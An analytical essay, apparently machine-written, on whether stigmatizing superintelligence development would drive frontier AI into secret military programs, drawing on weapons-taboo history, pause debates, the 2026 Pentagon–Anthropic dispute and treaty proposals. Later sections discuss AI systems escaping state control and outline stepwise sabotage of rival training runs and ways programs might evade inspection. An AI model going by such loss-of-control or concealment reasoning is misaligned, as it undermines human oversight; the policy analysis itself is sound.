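# Whether an AI taboo would push frontier development into secret state programs

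## What an AI taboo would be, and what the objection claims

Several companies say openly that they are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans in nearly every kind of thinking. Since 2025, a growing number of scientists, legislators and campaigners have argued that nobody should build it. Beyond a law against it, some want the work to become shameful, like making biological weapons, so that talented people refuse to do it and respectable institutions refuse to fund it. An AI taboo would be a shared judgment, enforced by stigma rather than inspectors, that building superintelligence or frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) is disreputable.

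Critics answer that a taboo would not stop the work. They argue that a government that fears its rivals would take it over, classify it and continue with fewer people watching than watch the companies now. Such a move from an open, stigmatized setting to a hidden one is called displacement. Continuing a program that a government was already hiding is not displacement, because the taboo did not cause it. The dispute depends on how states have behaved under earlier taboos, what AI development needs, and what "taboo" and "secret" mean, since both words are easy to use loosely.

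### Taboo, law and treaty

Political scientists developed the idea of a weapons taboo by studying nuclear and chemical weapons. Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, defines the nuclear taboo as a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first. The taboo is the belief that first use is wrong. Sixty years without a nuclear attack would not alone prove that anyone held that belief, because luck or fear of retaliation might partly explain the restraint. A norm is a standard of right and wrong, and a taboo is an especially forceful one. It concerns something people regard as dangerous, with a clear line beyond which they expect awful consequences.

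The nuclear taboo developed without a legal ban. The United States and other nuclear powers consistently voted against UN resolutions that declared nuclear use illegal, and no treaty explicitly banned it when Tannenwald wrote. The taboo also covers only the use of nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty lets five states own them, for the time being, and prepare to fire them. An AI taboo would have to condemn development itself, which is harder to enforce through disapproval because a training run (the long computation that produces a model) can finish without outsiders hearing of it, while the whole world notices a nuclear attack.

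The taboo on chemical weapons followed the same pattern. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, trace it to the Hague Conference of 1899, where delegates banned asphyxiating shells that nobody had yet developed, largely because they thought the ban would not matter much. States broke the ban in the First World War. Diplomats revived it in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, again as a ban on use that left states free to prepare for chemical warfare. It then held even where forces had no retaliation in kind to fear. American forces, for example, did not gas Japanese troops dug into caves and tunnels on the Pacific islands. Efforts to extend the norm from use to possession came later and met more resistance.

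Violators of the chemical weapons taboo have tended to lie. Iraq did not admit to using chemical weapons against Iran until the last year of their war in the 1980s, and in 2013 both sides in Syria denied carrying out a large chemical attack. Price (2013), a political scientist who wrote the standard history of the taboo, thinks the Syrian denials reinforced it, since both sides were conceding that no legitimate state could do such a thing. He is probably right that denials can reinforce a taboo on using a weapon. But they also support the critics' objection to a taboo on building AI, because a taboo strong enough to make violators lie is also strong enough to make them build in secret.

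A law adds courts and punishments within one country. A treaty binds the states that join it, and an inspected treaty also lets outsiders check sites, records or equipment. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is backed by a strong taboo but has no inspection system. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (2024) cites the lack of inspections as one reason it is so hard to know what countries are doing in their laboratories. It reports a count of 23 countries that had, or probably had, a biological weapons program at some point since 1915. Most gave theirs up by the time they joined the convention, but the Soviet Union and Iraq ran hidden programs after signing it.

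Some of the firmest opponents of superintelligence put little trust in disapproval for this reason. Leahy and Alfour, in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, write for the campaign group ControlAI, which wants an international prohibition with mutual monitoring, backed by sanctions and export controls. They oppose even a purely American ban on new data centers, arguing that China would have no reason to follow. The secrecy objection is much stronger against a taboo alone than against a scheme like theirs, but people often use arguments against one to attack the other.

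### How stigma acts on a field

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist, described the mechanism in *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023). (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of work.) He starts with recruits, since anyone able to build frontier models can find other well-paid work, and AI researchers are used to prestige and not to being despised. Investors can add AI to the industries they already avoid, such as tobacco and weapons. Disgust also spreads by association, so a large corporation that owns a small AI laboratory comes under pressure to sell it, and cloud providers, banks and law firms start to refuse AI work. Customers such as hospitals and schools can also stay away, because buying from a disgraced company would damage their own reputations.

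Some evidence suggests that reputation leads AI companies to change their practices rather than stop frontier development. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Amodei says that after a few such messages, the rivals almost always take more interest in the practice. He has an obvious stake in this account, but the recruits he describes care how a company builds frontier AI and still join one that builds it.

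AI companies regularly publish key technical results, as Leahy and Alfour complain, and journals and conferences could refuse them. That would slow the field, because laboratories learn from each other's papers. Unlike the other channels, refusing papers would also produce some secrecy before any government acts, because papers are one of the better ways for outsiders to learn what the laboratories can do.

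Miller argues that stigma paves the way for law, and that a worldwide rule on AI is probably impossible without worldwide stigma. His examples are chemical weapons after the First World War and human cloning in the 1990s. The chemical history is more complicated than he suggests, because the first ban came before the weapon. Price and Tannenwald also give much of the credit for the interwar ban to the chemical industry and the gas-warfare lobby, whose exaggerated warnings, meant to win tariffs and budgets, frightened people into wanting gas outlawed. AI executives who advertise how dangerous their products are may be running a similar risk. On cloning, a commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* pointed out that cloning experiments are harder to hide, that every other part of the economy needs computing power too, and that "doing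 AI" is a vaguer category than using human stem cells. A taboo needs a clear line between what is allowed and what is not. Tannenwald argues that the line between nuclear and conventional weapons had to be created, partly through a 1948 UN definition of "weapons of mass destruction", and nobody has yet drawn a widely accepted line for AI.

Most of these channels have little effect on a government program. A defense ministry has no share price or customers, and it does not want to publish its classified results. It still has to recruit staff and answer to politicians. Much of the disagreement over displacement is about how much those two channels can restrain a program without the others.

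### Opinion in December 2026

Many people now publicly oppose superintelligence, but they ask for different things. The superintelligence statement of October 2025 calls for a ban until scientists broadly agree that the work can be safe and the public strongly supports it. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence*, an essay hostile to the campaign, reports more than 30,000 signatures, including those of the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The signatories did not ask for a general slowdown of AI, and the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* presents them as supporters of controllable tools for health, energy and education.

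Bernie Sanders, an independent US senator, also wants a ban. His bill of September 2026 would permanently prohibit superintelligence and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). It would also hold back any system trained with more than 10^25 computing operations until a federal review process exists, with up to 20 years in prison for violations (Landes 2026, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*). In November the bill and its House companion were still in committee. On December 2 Sanders repeated on the Senate floor his calls for both the pause and the ban. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo 2026) describes bills in Britain as well as the United States.

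In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. An open letter in July 2026 had already used the title "Pacing the Frontier". Amodei rejects the option of not building AI at all, partly because that would leave it to authoritarian powers, an argument related to the displacement objection. In late November he followed with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, in which he said Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successor. He wants Congress to make every frontier laboratory wait 60 to 90 days.

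The heads of OpenAI hold a position close to Amodei's. Phillips (2026), in *Call Me A Radical*, quotes Sam Altman and Greg Brockman calling on the same day for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", with proof of safeguards at each new threshold. They are setting conditions for building superintelligence, on the assumption that someone will build it. People who want a ban see a clear difference between such conditions and stopping development. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to ease off the accelerator when he ought to stop the car.

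None of this is a taboo yet. Almost all of it asks governments to act, and very little of it treats the builders as disgraced. One exception, *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people*, calls for naming as evil those who lead, staff, fund and lobby for the industry, but it reads as an appeal to reluctant allies. Investors have not shunned the industry. Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that they rose about 7 percent on the morning its training delay made headlines, though index funds had to buy that day anyway. On December 1, Amazon released a large open model, which anyone can download and modify. Voters passed about 33 local measures against data centers in November, but Landes warns against reading these as votes on AI research, since the complaints were mostly about utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

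The nuclear precedent suggests how far off an AI taboo is. Tannenwald lists four ways in which the nuclear taboo formed: pressure from social movements, governments denouncing their rivals' weapons, leaders' personal scruples, and repeated non-use of the bomb until restraint became an obligation. AI has the first of these and perhaps a little of the third. It has nothing like the last, because every few months the industry repeats the act that a taboo would forbid. Even an enormous movement can come long before a taboo is established. Some 500 million people signed the Stockholm appeal, a Soviet-backed petition against the atomic bomb, in 1950, but Tannenwald says the taboo began to settle into institutions only after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. During those years the Soviet Union proposed a ban on nuclear use while building its own arsenal.

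### What "secret" can mean

People who predict that AI will "go secret" may have in mind a government laboratory, where the state owns the site and classifies the results, and staff may be unable to tell their families what they do. They may instead mean a company working under a classified contract. Lockheed Martin, for example, is a well-known public company, but the critical details of its F-35 fighter are secret. The two arrangements can also be combined. The army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, but companies and universities did much of the work. The difference matters for the theory of stigma because a contractor has shareholders, other customers and a reputation to protect, while a government laboratory has almost none of these.

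A company can also keep its best model to itself without any state involvement. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, one of several limits on release that year. Employees can resign and talk, and a listed company has to tell investors about matters that might cost them money. Anthropic's share prospectus, for example, disclosed a delay in training a month before Amodei's essay did. A secret state program is one that a government runs or pays for, in its own laboratory or through a classified contract, and conceals from the public and from other states. A company's unreleased model does not meet that definition, so a rise in the number of such models would not by itself show that governments are taking over the work.

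### The claims inside the objection

The objection sounds like a single prediction, but it makes four claims, and each one can fail without the others.

1. Governments would still want frontier AI after it became disreputable. Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, an article by the security researcher Muhammad Amir, gives the usual reason: states associate AI with survival and military advantage, and none will hold back while it suspects that a rival has not. Tannenwald's work suggests a way for this to be wrong, since she argues that a taboo can change what leaders take their interests to be, and not merely the price of pursuing them.
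2. Governments could do the work without the open industry. Today's frontier rests on private capital, commercial chip production, published research and a small pool of people with other options. A state might capture enough of this to continue, or it might inherit a field that stops advancing once the open part closes.
3. Governments could hide it. Amir observes that inspectors can examine a centrifuge cascade but cannot inspect a model in the same way. Models, however, come out of data centers, which are large and use a great deal of electricity.
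4. The result would be worse than open development. This needs a comparison with what the companies would otherwise have done, and with any secret programs that would have existed anyway. A hidden program might have weaker safeguards and fewer critics. It might also be smaller and slower, and a danger that arrives later can be a lesser one.

Someone who gives each claim an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, ends up at about 41 percent for all four. This calculation understates the critics' case a little, because a program that fails to stay hidden could still be dangerous, but it shows how much confidence the objection needs at every step. The claims are also in tension. The more chips, power and specialists a government needs to stay at the frontier, the more there is for other governments to notice, and a program small enough to escape notice may be too small to matter.

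## The case that a taboo would move frontier work into secret programs

People who make this argument rarely mention a taboo. Most argue against a pause, a legal halt to training more capable models, and they disagree about where the work would go instead. Some expect it to move into classified military programs, while others expect it to move into illegal private laboratories or continue openly under foreign governments. Only the military version matches the claim about secret state programs, and few people have explained it in detail.

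### What its holders predict

A commenter on an AI safety forum, explaining their doubts about the campaign group PauseAI, argued that a pause would move frontier AI into the military. Militaries already do some AI research, the commenter wrote, and it is easy to ignore only because companies are ahead. A government could probably stop the companies but not the military, so defense AI would become the frontier in about three years. In the commenter's view, it could no longer be paused after that, because doing so would require a treaty against secret military research. The commenter added that states spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on military research, most of it secret. That overstates the secrecy, since the Pentagon publishes most of its research budget, but the classified part is still tens of billions of dollars a year.

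The commenter did not explain the three-year figure. It would make sense if military laboratories were about three years behind the companies and then advanced as fast as the companies had. At half that speed, they would need six years. Taking the lead would also be easier because everyone else would have stopped developing better models. Even a slow military program would have the world's best model once it passed the last commercial one, though at first that model might be hardly better than what the public already had.

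Another forum user suggested that no government seemed to have committed to training its own frontier models for military use because officials reasonably guess that they could not keep up with private companies. If so, the companies' lead discourages military programs, and halting the companies would remove that restraint. This is only a guess about officials' motives. But without some such reason, a taboo would not push frontier work into state programs, because governments would keep doing whatever they were already doing.

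One commenter in these discussions welcomed the prospect of underground research. The commenter thought the main danger was that thousands of researchers can share results, so small teams that cannot publish, raise money or sell anything would advance far more slowly. This is plausible for illegal private teams but less reassuring about a military program, which has a budget and can share results among its own laboratories.

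The older versions of the argument come from a debate that Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted in September 2023, when a pause would have frozen development at GPT-4. According to *Pause For Thought*, Astral Codex Ten's summary from the following month, the participants disagreed even about what a pause meant. Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, argued that a pause would raise the risk of catastrophe by pushing research underground, weakening safety research and causing sudden jumps in capability.

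The secret developers in Belrose's essay are mostly private. She expected illegal laboratories to form inside the countries that paused and to train their models remotely on hardware in countries that had not. She also expected the least safety-conscious researchers to join laboratories abroad, perhaps without leaving home. She mentioned secret government work only briefly, saying that some governments could sign a treaty "while covertly continuing AI research". She did not describe a government classifying its own industry's work. She rejected the ban on chemical weapons as a precedent because she thought AI would be far more useful to an army than gas, and she expected a race like the one for nuclear weapons.

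In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett (2023) described countries defecting openly, as tax havens do, and did not discuss secret programs. Governments would all gain from a common minimum tax on capital, yet some country always gains more by undercutting it. The potential gain from AI is much larger, and Barnett thought that a country that broke the agreement might be richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. He also expected defecting to become cheaper. The cost of computation has halved every two or three years, so even a ban that raised hardware costs by 1,000 percent might stop being effective in about ten years.

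Barnett concluded that enforcing a long pause would probably require something like a world government. A government that believed his figures might hide its program at first, but only until it was too strong to punish. He also estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance of open-ended legal restrictions that would delay advanced AI by more than ten years. If the upper part of that range is plausible, displacement into secret programs is not certain.

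Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, discusses the military in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He is already inclined against long delays. He compares the roughly 40 years an average person has left with the 1,400 that superintelligent medicine might give them. On his simplest model, people alive today should accept any risk of extinction below 97 percent. He then lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire.

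Three of the 14 items on Bostrom's list describe ways a pause could displace AI work. The work may be "driven underground" or taken up elsewhere by less scrupulous developers. States may sign an international agreement and cheat through covert programs. Or the pause may exempt national security and push AI from the civilian sector into the military, where Bostrom expects more destructive uses, less democratic oversight and perhaps less competent safety work. Bostrom also warns that even without a law, a campaign against superintelligence may advertise its strategic importance and so intensify competition between states. This risk applies directly to a taboo, because calling a technology the most dangerous ever built also gives militaries a reason to want it.

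Bostrom calls these dangers quite plausible but does not estimate their probability, and he thinks the design of a ban matters a great deal. An international prohibition that covered all frontier development, with effective verification, might avoid militarization. Without tight enforcement, the work would continue in the least cooperative states or in hidden programs. His worry about stigma is different. He fears that a ban growing out of a movement which "stigmatizes the very idea of superintelligence" might never end, and that humanity would permanently lose the benefits.

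This is almost the opposite of the displacement objection, since a stigma that keeps a ban in place forever has evidently restrained someone. Both fears can come true only if the stigma is permanent for civilians while the military exception survives. That is possible, and it may be the worst outcome for people on both sides.

One supporter of a pause replied that most of Bostrom's list describes a pause that has failed, and that a failed pause does not show that racing ahead is safer. The logic is fair, but it supports an inspected treaty more than a taboo.

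PauseAI itself acknowledges in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* that AI development "might go underground", with a rogue state building in secret and reaching superintelligence first. The group answers that governments can track sales of AI chips, that large clusters need too much power and too many special buildings to hide easily, and that the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan control the supply of chips. It adds that hidden work would attract less money if nobody could sell the results.

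These answers work better against a rogue state than against the country in the lead. The United States would be one of the governments controlling the chips, so export controls would not stop its own military. Losing a market would not deter a defense ministry either. PauseAI also relies on a treaty backed by sanctions and, in extreme cases, force.

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation*, Leicht objects to the fatalism in arguments of this kind. He was answering a 2025 strategy paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, which treats AI as a matter of military rivalry on the model of nuclear deterrence. Leicht argues that AI's move into national security is not inevitable and that people should stop treating it as if it were. As his title suggests, officials who keep hearing that a military takeover of AI is inevitable have a reason to start one early.

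### How the work would move

The argument starts with a buyer that wants AI whatever the public thinks of it, and in the United States the Defense Department is such a buyer. *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic* (Valinsky, 2026) reports that 1.3 million of the department's personnel had used its GenAI.mil platform by May 2026, when the platform was five months old. Newer suppliers say the military now brings them onto its secret and top-secret networks in under three months, down from 18 months or longer, according to Republic World's *Pentagon Reaches Agreements With Top AI Companies, But Not Anthropic*. In August the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok to GenAI.mil, which already offered Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

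The military also wants models that refuse fewer requests. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports that the Pentagon sought a tool with "minimal refusal rates". The public learned of this because The Intercept, a news site, sued for the records.

All of this is demand for using AI, but the displacement argument needs demand for building it. The closest recorded example is the adaptation of existing models. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that officials in September described early deployments of frontier models tuned for military use. Tuning a finished model costs far less than training a new one, and it depends on a company having trained the original. A taboo that closed the companies would force the Pentagon to choose between keeping its old models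 and learning to build new ones, a choice no military has yet been seen to make.

The rules would also have to exempt the military, as the broadest AI law so far, the European Union's AI Act, does. Article 2(3) excludes systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a private contractor does the work. A product with both military and civilian uses still has to comply. The exclusion comes more from the EU treaties, which make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, than from a judgment about military AI.

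The AI Act is a weak guide to a ban on superintelligence because it regulates products and does not stop anyone from building frontier models. Arms control treaties are a better comparison, and they primarily restrict militaries. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, governments promise never to develop such weapons under any circumstances, though they may do research for protective purposes. The Soviet Union broke the treaty by running Biopreparat, its hidden biological weapons organization, rather than relying on an exemption. Exemptions therefore matter most if the taboo becomes ordinary domestic law, as it might through the American bills.

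A taboo has no written exemptions, but people can make their own. Someone who thinks it shameful for a company to build superintelligence may feel differently about a government program that officials describe as protection against a rival's program. Campaigners could try to prevent this by explicitly condemning military work from the start. The October 2025 statement against superintelligence helps because it does not distinguish between companies and governments, but most of the public argument since then has been about companies.

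The argument also assumes that staff and chips would become available to the state. The chips might not have to move. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* explains that Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle provide the computing for the Pentagon's new classified AI, so the military can use existing secure clouds. A government could rent more of that computing. But a taboo on building better models would not free up most of the chips, since companies would still need them to run the models they already had. Whether staff would be available is harder to predict, given the other well-paid work that Miller mentioned.

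Finally, stigma would change who is left. Suppose a laboratory employs 1,000 people, of whom 300 care a lot about safety. If disgrace drives out half of the 300 and a tenth of the other 700, 780 people remain, and the careful group's share falls from 30 percent to 19 percent, or 150 people. Belrose fears a similar effect, in which the least safety-conscious researchers would move abroad. This argument assumes that the people who dislike disgrace are also the people who care about safety. But some careful researchers stay in a disreputable job because they think a worse person would replace them.

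### Four times that refusal moved military work

Stigma has pushed military research out of respectable institutions before, and the best-known American cases began on campuses during the Vietnam War. In April 1969, students at Stanford occupied an electronics laboratory that did classified work for the military. They also objected to research on chemical weapons and counterinsurgency at the Stanford Research Institute, or SRI, a contract research organization that the university owned. Stanford ended classified research on campus. In 1970 its trustees made SRI independent, and SRI kept working for the Defense Department.

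Many of the protesters had instead wanted the university to keep SRI and forbid the work, because an independent SRI would answer to nobody on campus. They were right about that, but SRI did not become noticeably more secret after the separation. Its classified projects had already been classified, and its artificial intelligence group kept publishing Pentagon-funded research, including the planning software behind Shakey, an early mobile robot.

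MIT went through much the same thing with its Instrumentation Laboratory, which designed guidance systems for the Apollo spacecraft and the Navy's Polaris and Poseidon missiles. After large protests in 1969, a review panel urged MIT to keep the laboratory and move it toward civilian work. MIT gave it up instead, and in 1973 it became the independent Charles Stark Draper Laboratory. It stayed in Cambridge, near the campus, and later designed guidance for the Trident missile. MIT kept its other large military laboratory, Lincoln, which still does classified research.

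In both cases the owner changed, but the sponsor, most of the staff and the level of classification stayed the same. This suggests that if AI work did move, whole teams might move together to a new owner, which would be much easier for a government than hiring researchers one by one. The universities did lose their influence. Before the separations, a professor or a student newspaper could press a university president about missile guidance, but afterwards they could only write to Congress.

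Google's withdrawal from Project Maven, which used machine learning to pick out objects in drone footage, is an example much closer to AI. After Google's part in the project became public in March 2018, thousands of employees signed a letter of protest and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract, which ran until 2019, and published principles that ruled out work on weapons. The resignations were too few to change the company's character, but the protest worked through the recruitment channel that Miller described, because managers feared losing more people.

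The Pentagon then gave much of the work to Palantir, a data-analysis company with long experience working with intelligence agencies. Maven grew without becoming secret. Palantir sells a system under the Maven name, and NATO bought a version in 2025. The public probably knows more about Maven now than it did when Google was quietly working on it.

Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. That July, the Pentagon chose Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic to supply AI for national security missions (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*).

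Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the most direct evidence about frontier models, though stigma had little to do with it. According to Harris and Cho's briefing for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, the company claimed in June 2024 to be the first to put frontier models on classified government networks. Valinsky reports that by early 2026 Claude was the only AI model on the Pentagon's classified network, while TechSpot reports that it was one of a few. Claude had arrived there largely through Palantir's Maven platform.

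The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused two of them. It said that current models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, and that mass surveillance of Americans violated their rights. On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. On March 3, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk. The government thus stigmatized a supplier that had set conditions, using a label it had previously reserved for firms linked to foreign adversaries.

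On May 1, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven other companies for its classified networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and the startup Reflection. Some accounts add Oracle. According to Vincent, by September the Pentagon was ready to move all of its classified AI work off Claude within weeks. Google had left Maven, the program through which Claude reached classified networks, and was now among the companies replacing Claude there.

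The work did not become more secret, because it had been classified from the start and the Pentagon publicly named its new suppliers. Details were scarce both before and after. The Intercept had to sue for records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes the relationship as intimate.

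The conditions on the work may have loosened. The new agreements allow "lawful operational use", which is close to what Anthropic had refused. Several new suppliers have said the military will not use their technology for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, but outsiders cannot easily check this. The change also had a drawback for the military. Pentagon staff told Reuters they were reluctant to give up Anthropic's tools, which they considered better than the alternatives.

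In August, a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic in its challenge to the designation, finding that the government had retaliated against the company for speaking publicly. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld a separate designation under another law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges did not require any sign of hostile intent. They relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. Anthropic was still contesting the ruling in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

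If the ruling stands, the government may treat a supplier's scruples as a security risk. That would strengthen the selection effect, because the state would remove reluctant suppliers as well as wait for them to leave. Seventeen former national security officials made a similar point when they asked the court to reconsider. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their warning that no company can promise safe products if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to a designation. Public opinion favored Anthropic, since Harris and Cho note that public use of Claude surged after the dispute.

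These cases show fairly clearly that one institution's refusal does not stop a determined state buyer, but not that refusal drives work into secrecy. None of them involved a government training its own frontier model. The Pentagon could always find another supplier because the disapproval was limited to a campus or a company. Most Americans in 1970 did not think missile guidance shameful, and neither did the officials who paid for it. An AI taboo of the kind Tannenwald describes would make officials themselves reluctant to ask for the work.

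But a taboo would probably reach recruits, universities and companies with a public image years before it reached defense ministries. During those years the ministries would still want AI while their most careful suppliers were leaving, as happened at Stanford and MIT. The displacement argument is strongest for that period, and the length of that period depends on whether governments can come to share the taboo.

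## The case that a taboo would restrain governments too

Officials belong to the societies they govern, so ministers and generals follow the same news as everyone else. They also take advice from scientists who trained alongside the researchers a taboo would shame. In a democracy, they can lose their jobs when voters turn against a policy. A secret program needs a politician to approve it and a budget office to fund it, and those people might come to find it as repugnant as the public does. Tannenwald's history of the nuclear taboo gives this argument some support, because she counts leaders' personal scruples among the taboo's causes.

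Shame alone would probably not restrain governments, so the stronger version of the case relies on fear. A defense minister spends much of the day reading about rivals and may well excuse the state from a taboo aimed at companies. The public also has less influence on officials where the government controls the press, so a taboo could take hold in Washington and London years before it reached Beijing.

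### A danger to the state that builds it

A government that hides a weapons program expects to gain something from it. With superintelligence, the gain would be a decisive advantage, a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on its rivals. But a state gains that lead only if the system does what the state wants. If the system escapes control, no state has the advantage, and the one that built it is in as much danger as its rivals. A government that thought escape almost certain would therefore see nothing to gain from building superintelligence in secret.

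Biological weapons differ from superintelligence because their builder hopes to be safe from them. A state can vaccinate its troops, choose a germ such as anthrax that does not spread from person to person, and release it far from home. These protections may fail, but a ministry can include them in its plans. The greatest danger also comes when someone uses the weapon. Building superintelligence would itself be reckless, because the danger would begin inside the developer's own data center as soon as it succeeded, before anyone had decided to use the system against an enemy.

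*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the safety researcher Hendrycks, the former Google head Schmidt and Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, describes several ways to lose control of AI. Armies and companies might hand more and more decisions to AI because slower competitors lose. One person might release a capable system without safeguards. A government might also let AI systems do AI research on their own. Even if that made progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year. The paper argues that a state that did this at full speed with today's safeguards would probably lose control.

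Hendrycks and colleagues still doubt that the danger would stop every state. During the Cold War, people who said "Better dead than Red" meant that losing to the Soviet Union was worse than risking nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would accept a risk of 10 percent or more for the same reason. They contrast this with the first atomic test, which some scientists feared might ignite the atmosphere. They write that the physicist Arthur Compton would accept a risk of at most three in a million, and that the test went ahead because calculations put the risk below that. Nobody can do a similar calculation for superintelligence, so officials can choose the estimate that suits them.

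Officials may also accept that the technology is dangerous in general but believe they can build it safely. A government that thinks its rival's laboratory is careless and its own is careful will treat the rival's program as a reason to build. The fear argument is also weaker for frontier AI than for superintelligence, because a model that finds flaws in an enemy's software is useful even to a government that would never build anything much more capable. A secret program could aim to stop just before its models became dangerous, although nobody knows where that point is.

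### Leaders who already believe in the danger

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has done more than most groups to work out what frightened governments might agree to. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from its technical governance team, drafts a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in Sanders's bill, and restrict research that advances AI toward superintelligence.

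Critics told the team that China would sign such a treaty and then cheat. The team replied that leaders who expected superintelligence to kill everyone would behave differently from leaders negotiating over ordinary weapons. Such leaders would let foreigners inspect their data centers in exchange for inspecting everyone else's, and would spend billions improving the inspections if the early ones proved too weak. They would also threaten countries that refused and, as a last resort, destroy those countries' AI infrastructure. The team thinks the main obstacle is political will, because the inspections look feasible.

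This argument is good, but it answers a narrower question than the one about a taboo, because it assumes that leaders already believe in the danger. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that in mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They also don't think belief alone would be enough. A worried government can only guess how worried its rival is. Scher and colleagues expect each side to assume that the other is hiding chips, so they make verification central to the treaty.

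The Cold War offers a precedent. In 1985, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Neither side disarmed because of the declaration, but in 1987 they signed a treaty that eliminated their intermediate-range missiles and placed resident inspectors outside a missile plant in each country.

Asked whether drug cartels might hire AI researchers after a ban, a team member expected ideological, social and peer pressure, along with government efforts to stop recruitment, to keep most researchers away. That stigma could also make it harder for a ministry to staff a secret program, though a ministry, unlike a cartel, can appeal to patriotism.

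Fear of cheating could even give believers a reason to build. Some people have suggested to the team that, during a halt, international authorities should run a closely supervised "shadow" project to learn how far a hidden one might have gone. The team has not decided whether this is a sensible precaution. A single government could use the same reasoning to justify its own secret program, which it would probably call defensive.

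### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments to restrain each other even if some do not fear losing control of AI. A rival's superintelligence threatens a state whether or not the rival can control it, so that state has a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can devastate the other even after suffering a first strike.

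In their account, spies would first learn where the project is and who works on it. Hackers or recruited insiders could then tamper with training data or quietly spoil a training run, much as the Stuxnet worm damaged Iran's uranium enrichment program. If that failed, the attackers could openly launch cyberattacks on the data center's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the site. Building the data center deep underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and push the project's total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and insiders could still betray it.

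Each of these steps depends on someone finding the project. Hendrycks and colleagues think satellites can easily spot undeclared data centers. A government that disagrees will be much less deterred. If it expects a 50 percent chance that a rival discovers its program in time, and a 50 percent chance that the rival then attacks successfully, it faces a one-in-four chance of successful sabotage. Some governments would take that risk.

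In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi Mowshowitz also doubts that this kind of deterrence already exists. It would require governments to take superintelligence seriously, to know that their rivals do too, and to expect those rivals to attack. He points out that North Korea correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to stop its nuclear program. He is unsure what a few months of delay would achieve, and he thinks the rewards for secrecy would be immense. Today's laboratories are easy to find partly because nobody is trying hard to hide them.

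The threat of sabotage could also increase secrecy, since attackers can hit only what they find. Governments that wanted to continue would have a reason to hide their work even without a taboo. Quiet sabotage can also fail as a deterrent because training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons. This gives saboteurs cover, but a government that blames a software bug has no new reason to fear its rival.

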